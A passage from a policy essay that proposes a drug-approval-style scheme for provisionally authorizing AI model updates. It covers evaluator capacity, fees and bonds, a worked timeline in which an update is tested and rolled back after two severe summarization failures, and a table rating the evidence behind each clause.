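Avoiding the queue is better still. If evaluators can finish 10 re-evaluations a month and the approver accepts 12, the backlog after a year is 24, or more than two months' work. The approver should grant a provisional authorization only when an evaluation team is free to start, even though some good updates will have to wait.

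Developers could pay for more evaluators. Companies' fees already cover about 80% of FDA reviewers' salaries, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, and critics say this gives the industry too much influence. A flat application fee carries some of that risk. Late fees should go to the public treasury, because an approver that kept them would profit from delay.

### Version 2 under the rule

Suppose the service handles 1 million conversations a day, and version 2 is an update that writes better summaries of medical records. Both outcomes begin in the same way:

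- **Day −10:** The developer gives the evaluators the snapshot. Screening shows that version 2 refuses fewer harmful requests in Korean, so the approver requires re-evaluation. They agree on 3,000 tests and on a limit of one confirmed severe failure.
- **Day −3:** Version 2 passes the minimum tests. A practice rollback takes three hours.
- **Day −1:** The evaluators start the 3,000 tests, and the developer posts its bond.
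- **Day 0:** The approver publishes the authorization. Version 2 goes to 5% of users, all of whom have agreed to try it. It can summarize records but not change them.
- **Day 7:** The evaluators report 900 tests and no severe failures.
- **Day 14:** They have completed 2,000 tests and confirmed one severe failure, in which version 2 left a drug allergy out of a summary. The limit still holds, so version 2 stays in use.

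| Day | If version 2 passes | If version 2 fails on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Testing continues with no new failures | At 10:00, the evaluators confirm a second severe failure. By 13:00, all users are back on version 1 |
| 21 | The weekly report shows 2,600 tests and one failure | The developer uses its logs to find the summaries that version 2 wrote and tells the customers to check them |
| 24 | The evaluators finish the 3,000 tests | The developer asks for a hearing and argues that the second failure was a checker's error |
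| 28 | The approver grants full approval. Version 2 can go to everyone, and version 1 stays ready for 60 more days | At the hearing, doctors who don't know which version wrote the summary confirm the failure |
| 30 | Nothing lapses, because version 2 has its own approval | The authorization would have ended today in any case |
| 38 | The approver has published the results and returned the bond | The same, because the developer rolled back on time. It can submit a corrected snapshot as a new application |

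If the update passes, 95% of users will have waited 28 days for better summaries. One failure in 3,000 tests is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 630, so the approver must have decided beforehand that a rate that high was acceptable.

In the failing case, version 2 handles about 1 million conversations before the rollback, compared with 20 million if everyone had received it. If the rollback had waited for the hearing, version 2 would have handled another 400,000. *Phorecaster365* stresses that a rollback doesn't erase results people have already used, which is why the developer contacts its customers on day 21.

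### How well the evidence supports each clause

Drug evidence supports some of these clauses directly. Others rest on evidence about AI models or only on reasoning.

| Clause | Main support | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Testing under way before release | Faster outcomes for cancer drugs whose trials had started | Moderate; better-prepared sponsors may explain part of the difference |
| Published results | Prescribing fell after negative trials appeared | Moderate for drugs; for AI it depends on customers having a choice |
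| Automatic lapse, few extensions | Translarna, boscalid and late US trials | Good evidence of the problem, little on this solution |
| Failure criteria in advance | Disputes over Avastin and Pepaxto | A few cases |
| Rollback before the hearing | Pepaxto's halted sales; GPT-4o's quick rollback | A few cases |
| No new authorization while one is overdue | Sarepta's record | One company, and nobody has tried the remedy |
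| Screening tests and a named snapshot | Fine-tuning experiments and developers' disclosures | Good evidence of the problem, from AI rather than drugs |
| Limits on users and uses | Reasoning about exposure | No direct test |
| Rising fees and a bond | The model of a sponsor's incentives | Reasoning alone |
| Comparison with the last evaluated version | Statistics | Reasoning alone, but hard to dispute |
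| No authorization without a free evaluation team | Arithmetic of queues, and EU pesticide backlogs | Mostly reasoning |

An approver could test some of the weaker clauses by varying them. For example, it might randomly assign low-risk updates to a limit of 5% or 20% of users, then compare how soon faults are found and how many people they affect.
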